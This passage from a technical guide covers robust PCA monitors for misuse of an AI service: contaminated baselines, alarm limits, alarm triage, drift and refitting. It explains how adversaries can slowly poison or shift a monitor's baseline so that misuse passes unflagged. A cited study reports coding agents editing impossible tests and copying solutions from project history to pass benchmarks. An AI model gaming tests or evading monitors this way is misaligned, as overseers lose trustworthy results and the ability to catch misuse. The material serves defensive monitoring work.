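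3. Repeat with a narrower range of angles.
4. Remove the chosen direction from the data and search for the next one, until there are k directions.

The method assumes that most observations are normal and that normal variation shows up in most of them. Telemetry can violate the second assumption. If an account has no retries in more than half of its hours, the MAD of retries is zero, no matter how much the retry count varies in the other hours.

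PCA-GRID can also tilt towards misuse, because it may select a slanted direction in which both normal and misuse hours contribute to the spread. At 15 percent contamination, the first component in the example would turn by about 24 degrees, and the second would also tilt. About two thirds of the squared length of an 8-unit shift would still lie in the residual, enough to raise Q by over 40, whereas ordinary PCA would leave none of it there.

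#### Minimum covariance determinant

For MCD, the operator chooses a share of observations to keep, such as 75 percent, and the algorithm searches for the subset of that size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. It starts from small random subsets, fits a mean and covariance to each, keeps the observations with the smallest Mahalanobis distances, and refits until the subset stops changing. PCA on the resulting covariance matrix gives the components.

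The determinant is the product of the variances along the components. It is about 0.019 for the clean six-feature data and 0.81 with 15 percent misuse, so the search strongly favours subsets without misuse. MCD assumes that normal hours form a single, roughly elliptical cloud and that anomalies make up a smaller share of the data than the subset leaves out. It also needs many more observations than measurements. With 500 prompts and 3,072 activation values, every subset has a determinant of zero, so the determinant can't be used to choose between them. In the water-treatment experiments, contamination hurt a largely untuned MCD detector more than ordinary PCA, so an operator should test a robust method before assuming it will do better.

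#### Low-rank-plus-sparse decomposition

Another method, also known as robust PCA, splits the whole data matrix X into L + S, where L has low rank (its rows lie in a subspace with few dimensions) and S is sparse (most of its entries are zero). The usual algorithm minimises the sum of the singular values of L plus a constant times the sum of the absolute values in S. The method then takes the normal subspace from L.

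This method works best when anomalies affect scattered entries, such as a faulty token counter in a few hours. It works poorly when one script shifts many features in the same proportions, because those shifts form a rank-one matrix, which fits easily into L. Variants that remove whole rows suit misuse sessions better. Paffenroth's *Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks* reports low false alarm rates and reasonable detection on individual network packets, including packets from an attack that was absent from the training data. These are detection results, so they don't show how much aligned contamination the method can tolerate.

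### Setting limits on checked data

After fitting the final model, the operator can draw a random sample of hours from outside the training set, have people read them, remove any misuse and set the limits from the rest. The sample should be drawn from all of these hours, including any that trimming removed, because otherwise the highest normal scores would be missing and the limits would be too low. For the same reason, reviewers should judge what happened in each hour without seeing its score.

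With 200 checked hours, a limit at the second-highest score has an expected false alarm rate of 1 percent, but the true rate could easily be from 0.1 to 2.8 percent. One overlooked misuse hour would do little harm, since the limit would be the highest normal score. Two overlooked hours could put the limit among the misuse scores. A larger sample gives a more accurate limit and allows for more overlooked hours. If reading 1,000 hours is too much work, the operator can use the scaled chi-square limit with a smaller sample, provided the data are roughly Gaussian.

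### ANTIDOTE

ANTIDOTE, a monitor by Rubinstein and colleagues, combines robust PCA with a robust alarm limit. It uses PCA-GRID to find the normal subspace. To set the limit, it fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, to the values of Q in the training data, using only their median and MAD. A 1 percent limit is the median of Q plus about 5.6 times its MAD.

This limit hardly moves when a few percent of the scores are extreme. In the six-feature example with the clean model, 4-unit misuse in 5 percent of the tuning set raised the observed 1 percent quantile to about 20, but the Laplace limit would stay near 4. That is slightly below the correct limit of 4.8, so it would cause some extra false alarms on these data. On Abilene, the Jackson–Mudholkar limit was far too low for the residuals from PCA-GRID, while the Laplace limit was reasonable. An operator who changes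 the fitting method therefore also has to check the limit.

According to Nelson, one of ANTIDOTE's developers, the researchers trained the monitors on one week of Abilene traffic and tested whether they could detect large surges in the next week. The researchers inserted a surge into every flow at every five-minute interval, 290,304 in all. In some trials, they had also contaminated the training week with extra traffic designed to make the later surges look normal.

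Without this contamination, ordinary PCA missed 3.67 percent of surges. When the extra traffic raised the average load on the affected links by 10 percent, PCA missed 28 percent. It missed 38 percent when the contamination was based on complete knowledge of the network, which a real attacker would not have. For a given amount of contamination, ANTIDOTE's miss rate was about half of PCA's. At 20 percent extra traffic, PCA's performance was close to random guessing. On clean data, the two monitors performed similarly.

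*Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later account of this work, also reports a significantly lower false alarm rate for the robust monitor under contamination. But halving the 28 percent miss rate still leaves 14 percent, almost four times PCA's miss rate on clean data. The researchers chose the two test weeks because PCA had its lowest miss rates there, so both monitors might do worse in other weeks. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of the robust subspace from that of the new limit. The result supports robust fitting as a way to reduce the damage when the operator can't find all the contamination.

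### Newer cleaning methods

Recent methods are designed either to clean the data for any detector or to correct a detector that has already learned from contaminated data. None of the three described below has been tested with a subspace monitor on an AI service.

#### LogPurge

LogPurge, a method by Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to detect contamination from the meaning of log messages. It converts each sequence of messages into a vector, groups similar vectors into clusters and sends a few representative sequences from each cluster to the language model. It discards the clusters the model classifies as heavily contaminated. It then divides the remaining clusters into smaller ones and repeats the process, which can expose a small group of anomalies inside a mostly normal cluster.

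In a preliminary test, GPT-4o initially classified a cluster full of "Bad file descriptor" errors as mostly clean. Its output changed after it received rules about the system, such as that repeated execution failures indicate abnormal behaviour. LogPurge derives such rules from a validation set, so an operator would first need some sequences with known labels.

On two public datasets and one from industry, LogPurge removed an average of 98.74 percent of anomalies and kept 82.39 percent of normal sequences. Compared with the latest unsupervised methods for selecting training data, it raised F1 by 35.7 and 84.11 percent on the public datasets and by 149.72 percent on the industrial one. If it removed the same shares of anomalous and normal data from a 5,000-hour baseline containing 250 hours of misuse, about three hours of misuse would remain and ε would fall from 5 to 0.08 percent, but about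 840 normal hours would also be lost.

#### Self-contained cleaning

*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires neither labels nor an estimate of ε. The method trains an autoencoder for only ten rounds and, after each round, measures the cosine similarity between every observation and its reconstruction. This similarity tends to change more erratically between rounds for anomalies, so the method scores each observation by the standard deviation of its changes. It then uses an isolation forest to find unusual scores and deletes the corresponding observations.

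Across eight detectors and ten datasets, the cleaning raised F1 by an average of 11.2 percent and accuracy by 7.3 percent, and it kept at least 90 percent of normal observations. But the gains depended heavily on the detector. Average F1 rose by 0.27 for the neighbour-based detector LOF but by only 0.02 for the autoencoder, the detector most like PCA. The cleaning might therefore improve a subspace monitor's scores only slightly.

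The method had trouble separating anomalies from normal data once contamination exceeded about 23 percent, and it removed some observations even from clean data. Two of the published p-values are also greater than 1, which is impossible. They concern the reduction in contamination, so the F1 results don't depend on them, but the error is a reason to replicate the study.

#### Post-hoc adjustment

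Sometimes an operator can't refit the monitor, for example because another company supplies it. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) presents EPHAD, a method that corrects the monitor's scores instead. It uses a second source of evidence, T, which is higher for observations that look normal, and a constant, β, that controls how much weight T gets. When EPHAD is applied to Q, the adjusted anomaly score is Q − T/β. T could come from a rule written by experts, a pretrained model or another anomaly detector.

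Suppose captured misuse has a Q of 2.8 and the limit is 14.2. If a rule detects signs of a stolen key and assigns those hours a T/β of −20, the adjusted score is 22.8 and the monitor raises an alarm. But the correction depends on the quality of the evidence. Patra and Ben Taieb prove that it brings the estimated distribution closer to that of normal data only if the average of T/β over normal observations exceeds the logarithm of the average of exp(T/β) over the contaminated data.

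This condition can be hard to meet. Suppose ε = 5 percent, β = 1 and the rule gives 1 to observations that look normal and 0 to suspicious ones. Even if the rule gives 0 to every anomaly, the condition fails once the rule also gives 0 to about 9 percent of normal observations. A larger β gives the rule less weight, so the condition allows more mistakes.

Patra and Ben Taieb tested EPHAD on 26 tabular datasets, eight image datasets and one industrial dataset, and report that it worked with a range of detectors and sources of evidence. In some tests, the evidence was LOF computed on the new data. On an AI service, LOF could fail if one script produced many similar hours of misuse, because each hour would have close neighbours and look normal.

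### Rare legitimate users

The main drawback of cleaning is that it also removes data from legitimate users who behave unusually. Suppose that 100 of the 5,000 baseline hours come from a few customers who run large overnight jobs, and that these hours lie 8 units from the mean in the same direction as the misuse in the example. Trimming will remove all 100, because Q and T² measure only distance, not whether a job was permitted or run with a stolen key.

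After the refit, the customers' overnight jobs set off false alarms. In a new set of 5,000 hours, all 100 hours of overnight jobs exceed the 1 percent limit on Q, and the other 4,900 hours produce about 49 false alarms. The overnight jobs therefore cause about two thirds of the false alarms in 2 percent of the hours. If an alarm slows or suspends an account, this disrupts the same customers every night.

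A high retention rate can hide this problem, because a method that keeps 90 percent of normal observations could still delete every hour from a group that makes up 2 percent of the baseline. Masakuna and colleagues found that most of the normal points their method wrongly removed were in sparse regions or at the edges of those regions, where rare users would be. They assume that unusual training data are harmful noise, but acknowledge that rare cases can contain useful information. Losing a few odd readings may not matter much in a factory, but it can affect which customers get flagged on a service that has many kinds of them.

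The operator should therefore keep the removed hours in a separate file and group them by account and by direction. Reviewers can then read a few examples from each group. Five or ten examples from 100 similar hours may be enough to recognise an overnight job, but reviewers should include every account in case someone is misusing one.

The drawback of returning a legitimate group to the shared baseline is that the group's direction then looks normal for everyone. At 2 percent of the baseline, the overnight jobs would more than double the Q limit. If the group is stable and has enough data, a separate baseline is better. Otherwise, the operator can keep the shared baseline strict and send the group's alarms to a reviewer instead of acting on them automatically.

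### An acceptance test with known misuse

Before using the cleaned monitor, the operator should test the cleaning and the detection separately. To test the cleaning, the operator should add 50 known misuse hours to a copy of the 5,000-hour baseline, run the whole procedure and count how many of the 50 remain. The operator should do this once with hours from a single script and once with varied misuse, because the two affect the components differently. If most of the scripted hours remain, the procedure probably also missed any real misuse of that kind. The operator should then discard the copies so that the test data don't contaminate the real baseline.

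The operator can test detection by inserting other known misuse into a later period that was not used for fitting or for setting the limits. Staff can produce this misuse by running scenarios on test accounts. The operator can then mix the resulting sessions with normal activity, which matters because an account-hour with misuse usually also contains ordinary requests. The limits must stay fixed during the test.

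The operator should break the results down by type of misuse, because an average can hide poor detection of one type, as it could for the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles. If the monitor is tested on 59 independent examples of one type, not copies of the same session, and catches them all, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the miss rate for that type is below 5 percent.

The same test should measure false alarms for each user group, including the groups whose hours the cleaning removed. An operator might require a miss rate below 5 percent for each type of misuse and a false alarm rate below 2 percent for each group. If the monitor misses one type, the operator can use its average Q and T² to look for the likely cause. A low Q means the misuse hardly leaves the normal subspace, so the operator should audit the retained components again. If Q is well above its normal average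 but still under the limit, the limit may be too high, and the operator should recheck the hours used to set it. If both statistics are close to their normal averages even with a baseline that reviewers have read in full, the recorded features don't distinguish the misuse from normal use, and more cleaning won't help.

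## Running the monitor and refitting it

A monitor that passes its acceptance test can still raise more alarms than anyone can read. Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 1,000 are misuse. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent and a miss rate of 20 percent, the monitor raises about 800 true alarms and 100,000 false ones every day. At two minutes per alarm, reading them all would take 420 people working eight-hour shifts.

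The problem is the base rate, the share of all sessions that are misuse. Here it is one in 10,000, so even a small fraction of the normal sessions far outnumbers all the misuse sessions. A more sensitive monitor would hardly help, because even if it caught all 1,000 misuse sessions, 99 percent of its alarms would still be false.

### Stricter limits and repeated alarms

A stricter limit reduces false alarms much faster than it reduces true ones. The table assumes that normal and misuse scores are Gaussian with the same spread, and that they are far enough apart for a 1 percent limit to catch 80 percent of misuse.

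| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Misuse sessions caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 800 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 530 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 290 | 22% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 140 | 58% |

Another option is to raise an alarm only after repeated readings above the limit, as Vyas and Mercangöz did in their simulated chemical plant. *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho, 2017) describes this as a convention in industrial monitoring. If an AI service required two successive sessions from the same account to exceed the 1 percent limit, and sessions were independent, there would be about 1,000 false alarms a day. A single-session limit of 0.01 percent would produce the same number. The repetition rule would catch 94 percent of accounts that misuse the service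 in five successive sessions, compared with 82 percent for the stricter limit, but only about 2 percent of isolated misuse sessions, compared with about 29 percent.

Assuming that sessions are independent understates the number of false alarms, because an unusual but legitimate job often continues into the next session. If successive scores have a correlation of 0.8, about 38 percent of false alarms are followed by another, and the repetition rule leaves 38,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000. An operator should therefore measure the false alarm rate on real sequences of sessions rather than calculate it by multiplying probabilities.

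### Tracing an alarm to its features

Reviewers work faster if they know which features caused an alarm. Since Q is a sum of squares, it divides naturally into one contribution per feature:

cⱼ = eⱼ² = (zⱼ − pⱼ·t)²

Here zⱼ is feature j's deviation from the baseline mean, t is the vector of scores, and pⱼ is the row of P that holds feature j's weights in the retained components. The contributions add up to Q, and a contribution plot shows them as bars.

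The plot can show large contributions from features that are at their normal values. In the five-hour baseline, requests averaged 50 and tool calls averaged 30. Suppose a new hour has 50 requests and 70 tool calls, a deviation of (0, +40). The part inside the normal subspace is (20, 20), which leaves a residual of (−20, +20). Each feature contributes 400 to Q, although only tool calls differed from their average.

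This effect, called smearing, occurs because the model estimates each feature partly from the others, so one abnormal value distorts the estimates for the features correlated with it. If feature j alone changes by f, an otherwise average feature i has a contribution of f²(pᵢ·pⱼ)². The unchanged features with the largest contributions are therefore those with the most weight in the same retained components as feature j.

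Fuentes-García and colleagues compared contribution plots with three alternatives. They took normal observations, altered one to three randomly chosen features until Q or T² reached twice its limit, and measured how far the altered features stood out from the rest. The simplest alternative doesn't use the model and plots each feature's squared deviation with its original sign. In the example, this gives 0 for requests and +1,600 for tool calls, which is the correct diagnosis. This method usually did as well as the others or better, especially for T². The main exception was Q with as many features as observations, where contribution plots did better.

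The test favors the simple method because the altered features had large deviations individually. In an hour with 90 requests and 100 tool calls, both squared deviations are large, so the simple plot mainly shows that the account was busy. The residual of (−15, +15) shows that there were too few requests for that many tool calls. A reviewer can use the simple plot to see which features are far from average and the signed residuals to see which relation broke. Neither plot is likely to help much with activation monitors, because individual entries in an activation vector rarely have a known meaning. Reading the tokens with the highest Q is more practical.

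### Deciding what to read first

When reviewers can read only 500 sessions a day, the order of the alarms matters more than the exact limit. Camacho, García-Giménez and colleagues (2019), in *Multivariate Big Data Analysis for Intrusion Detection*, rank observations by a weighted sum of the two statistics, each divided by its 99th percentile in the baseline:

score = w × T²/(T² limit) + (1 − w) × Q/(Q limit)

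When they search the fitting data, they set w to the share of variance that the retained components capture. They reason that outliers in those data have pulled the components towards them, so the outliers tend to lie along directions of high variance. New anomalies can lie in any direction, so for new data they set w to the number of retained components divided by the number of features.

The choice of w matters in the six-feature example. A new hour of 4-unit misuse has an average Q of 17.2 and an average T² of 2. Its score is about 2.3 with w = 2/6. With w = 0.8, the weight for fitting data, it would be 0.85, which is lower than the score of an hour that just reaches both limits.

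Camacho and colleagues then trace each high-ranking minute back to the original logs. They identify the features with the largest deviations, count how many of these features each log line from that minute matches, and show the analyst the lines with the most matches first. In a simulated corporate network with 23.7 million firewall records, tracing the five highest-ranking minutes produced 450 log entries of only ten types. These entries revealed attempts to copy data out of the network, scans for vulnerable machines and an attack on a name server.

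Camacho and colleagues also applied the procedure to more than three months of traffic that they had collected from an internet provider as a baseline. One outlier came from a customer who had rented virtual machines to send spam, and this activity recurred throughout the period. The search extracted about 125,000 connections for this outlier, and all but 15 belonged to the spam campaign. The extracted logs were therefore relevant, but this result doesn't measure what share of all attacks the method found. Camacho and colleagues removed the attacks they had found before fitting the final model. An AI service could use the same procedure if each count in its telemetry kept a link to the messages and tool calls behind it.

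#### Comparing groups of agents

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) instead prioritises agent actions that are common in one group of runs and rare in others. The groups might be different models on the same tasks, or one model under different conditions. A language model first summarises what each tool call did and why, leaving out details of the task. The tool converts these summaries into vectors, places them on a two-dimensional map and compares how densely each group occupies each region. It then builds a reading list that favours regions where the target group is overrepresented, while keeping successive choices far apart so that reviewers don't read the same thing repeatedly.

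Zhong and colleagues tested this on more than 63,000 actions by coding agents. The table shows how far down the reading list the first confirmed misbehaviour appeared, on average.

| Test | Misbehaviour | Hodoscope | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Copying the solution from the project's history | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | Editing tests that no honest solution can pass | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, iQuest model | Searching the project's history for the fix | 3 | 29 |

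The amount of reading fell by a factor of 6 to 23. The Commit0 loophole was previously unknown, and after the benchmark's maintainers closed it, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent.

These positions come from pattern-matching rules that recognised clear cases, not from timing reviewers. They measure only how soon the first case appears. A reviewer might still need to read many more actions to find the other cases or a second kind of misbehaviour.

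Zhong and colleagues also tried ranking actions by how poorly they fitted the clusters of the other groups, which is closer to ordinary outlier detection. The first misbehaviour appeared at positions 4, 20 and 87, even though they had tuned the method with the correct labels. They attribute this to the method's inability to distinguish isolated oddities from a concentrated pattern. A residual monitor that ranks actions by Q could have the same weakness.

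Hodoscope needs a suitable comparison group, and it can miss behaviour that is equally common in every group or occurs in only a single run. In ImpossibleBench, 1.1 percent of the target actions were misbehaviour. That rate is far higher than one session in 10,000 but close to the share of alarms that were true in the first example, 0.8 percent. An operator could therefore try Hodoscope on the sessions that a residual monitor has flagged, using unflagged sessions for comparison. Nobody has tested this combination.

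Once reviewers recognise a pattern, they can add examples of it to the instructions of a language model that screens later alarms. This doesn't always help. With six examples from Hodoscope, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC for detecting cheating rose from 0.619 to 0.684, but the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 0.967 to 0.926.

### Four ways to handle drift

Normal behaviour changes as customers automate their work and the service adds tools. If normal hours in the six-feature example drift by one unit along the component with variance 0.2, each feature changes by only 0.4 standard deviations, but the false alarm rate for Q rises from about 0.8 to 4 percent. With 10 million observations a day, that adds more than 300,000 false alarms daily.

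A frozen reference, which the operator never refits, suffers from this problem in full. Its advantage is that no later misuse can enter it.

Refitting the model to a moving window of recent data lets it follow the drift. *MSNM-Sensor* (Magán Carrión, Camacho and colleagues, 2019) describes a network monitor that updates its PCA model every 60 minutes, gives recent data more weight, and recomputes its alarm limits, so that daily and weekly traffic cycles don't cause excessive false alarms.

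Such quick updates are risky when misuse is continuous. Suppose a monitor covers a single account, each hourly update gives the latest hour a weight of 5 percent, and someone starts using the account's stolen key for 8-unit misuse. The clean monitor catches the first hour. After one update, contamination is 5 percent and the monitor still catches nearly all hours of this misuse. After two updates, contamination is almost 10 percent and it catches a little over half. After three, contamination is 14 percent and it catches fewer than one in ten. An operator who sees two or three alarms followed by silence may conclude that the misuse has stopped.

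A delay before new data enter the baseline gives people time to discover misuse by other means. The right length depends on how long incidents take to discover. OpenAI found the June intrusion into the Australian health portal in mid-August, and Anthropic found a January incident in August. A 30-day delay would have let records of both incidents into the baseline, and a 90-day delay would have kept out only those of the OpenAI incident. But with a 90-day delay, even the newest data in the baseline are three months old, which leaves more drift uncorrected.

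The operator can also exclude flagged sessions from each refit, but this removes only the misuse that the monitor has already caught. In the first example, the monitor missed 200 of the day's 1,000 misuse sessions, and those would still enter the baseline. Exclusion can also stop the monitor from adapting. If a new product makes thousands of legitimate sessions look unusual, the monitor flags them, the refit leaves them out, and the next version flags them again.

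A sensible approach is to refit the monitor on a delayed moving window of sessions, excluding confirmed misuse. Reviewers should read a sample of the other flagged sessions and return the legitimate ones to the window. The operator can also keep the frozen reference running as a check, without sending every alarm to a reviewer.

### How far an adversary can move a baseline

Someone who knows that the monitor learns from recent sessions can change what it accepts by submitting a series of slightly unusual ones. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much an attacker can change a very simple detector this way. It keeps the mean of its training data, called the centroid, and accepts any observation within a fixed radius of that mean. Every accepted observation then updates the mean.

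The adversary's best strategy is to place each observation at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack it wants the detector to eventually accept. Suppose the adversary supplies all the new data. If the detector keeps a fixed window of n observations, i malicious observations move the centroid by i/n radii. If it starts with n observations and keeps all past data, they move the centroid by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. Moving the centroid by three radii therefore takes 3n malicious observations with a fixed window and about 19n when all data is kept. Keeping all past data is safer, but it makes the detector slow to follow legitimate changes.

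The outlook for the defender is better if normal data keep arriving. Let ν be the adversary's share of the new data and D the centroid's displacement in radii. Each malicious observation pushes the centroid forward by 1/n of a radius, while each normal one pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement never exceeds

D = ν/(1 − ν)

For a share of 5 percent, this ceiling is 0.053 radii, however long the adversary continues. An attack that lies a distance D outside the accepted region should fail below a critical share of D/(1 + D).

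Kloft and Laskov calculated critical shares of 5.5 to 15.2 percent for 20 real attacks on web servers, using normal requests recorded at a research institute. In simulations of the attack with the highest critical share, the attacker failed with 14 percent of the traffic and succeeded with 16 percent.

The formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting all normal data. If the centroid moves far enough, the detector starts to reject some of these data, so they pull the centroid back less strongly. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose stopping the updates and restoring a safe version when the false alarm rate exceeds a set level. With a maximum false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, the ceiling for a 5 percent share rises only slightly, to 0.058 radii. To measure the rate reliably, they suggest holding back new data for a period such as 24 hours before the detector learns from them.

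#### Why the bound does not carry over to PCA

The centroid detector has a fixed radius, which limits the influence of every accepted observation. A PCA monitor that filters its training data by Q alone has no such limit, because an observation can lie extremely far out along the normal subspace and still have a small Q. If its residual is small but not zero, that distance gives it enough leverage to rotate the retained components. Filtering by T² as well removes the most extreme cases.

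Refitting also changes the variances and alarm limits, whereas the centroid detector's radius stays the same. Suppose 10 percent of the six-feature baseline is misuse 1.9 units from normal, mild enough for more than half of it to pass the Q limit of 5.06. Refitting raises the limit to about 5.8, so misuse further from normal can pass in the next round. This feedback may level off, but Kloft and Laskov's proof doesn't cover it or subspace capture, which can happen suddenly.

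The proof also requires the average of normal data to stay the same, so that normal data always pull the centroid back to where it started. That condition doesn't hold for a service that refits because its users are changing. Critical shares of 5 to 15 percent are therefore not safe levels of contamination for a subspace monitor.

### Checking each refit against the frozen reference

An adversary or ordinary drift can change the baseline in steps too small to notice. A retained component that turns 5 degrees a week looks fairly stable from one refit to the next. After nine weeks of turning toward the same direction, it has turned 45 degrees, and misuse along that direction has lost half of its squared residual. The operator should compare each new fit with the frozen reference as well as the previous fit.

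The operator can compare the old and new fits in three ways. The angles between their subspaces show how far the components have moved. If both fits use the same feature scaling, the ratio of the new alarm limits to the old ones shows whether the monitor has become more permissive. The operator can also run both versions on the same day's sessions and have reviewers check a random sample of those that the frozen reference flags but the new version no longer does. If the sampled sessions come from a new product, the refit has probably worked as intended. If many come from a few unrelated accounts running the same script, the operator should investigate before using the new version.

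The operator should then repeat the acceptance test with known misuse. If the new version misses a type of misuse that the previous one caught, the operator should restore the previous version, even if that means more false alarms. This requires saving each version with its feature means, scales, components and limits. When legitimate behaviour has changed so much that the frozen reference flags most sessions, the operator needs a new reference, built from data that reviewers have checked as carefully as the original data.

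### When the AI model changes

An activation monitor needs a new baseline after any change to the model's weights. A telemetry baseline may still work after a small update, but the operator has to test this, for example by replaying 2,000 known-normal tasks on the new model. If the limits were set for a 1 percent false-alarm rate, about 20 tasks should raise an alarm, and more than 30 would suggest that the old limits are no longer valid.

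The operator should also run the known misuse on the new model. If misuse still scores well above normal sessions and only the false alarm rate has changed, new limits may be enough. If the two sets of scores overlap much more than before, the monitor needs a new baseline. The operator should repeat this test after any change to the tools, system instructions or temperature, even if the weights stay the same.

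A new model has no history, so its first baseline is small and easy to contaminate. The operator can use the replayed tasks as a provisional baseline until the delay for users' sessions has passed. During that time, the operator can keep a separate monitor on features that depend mainly on the user, such as the number of requests and the length of prompts. That monitor's old baseline should remain usable for longer than one that includes output length or tool calls, though users may also change their habits when a more capable model arrives.
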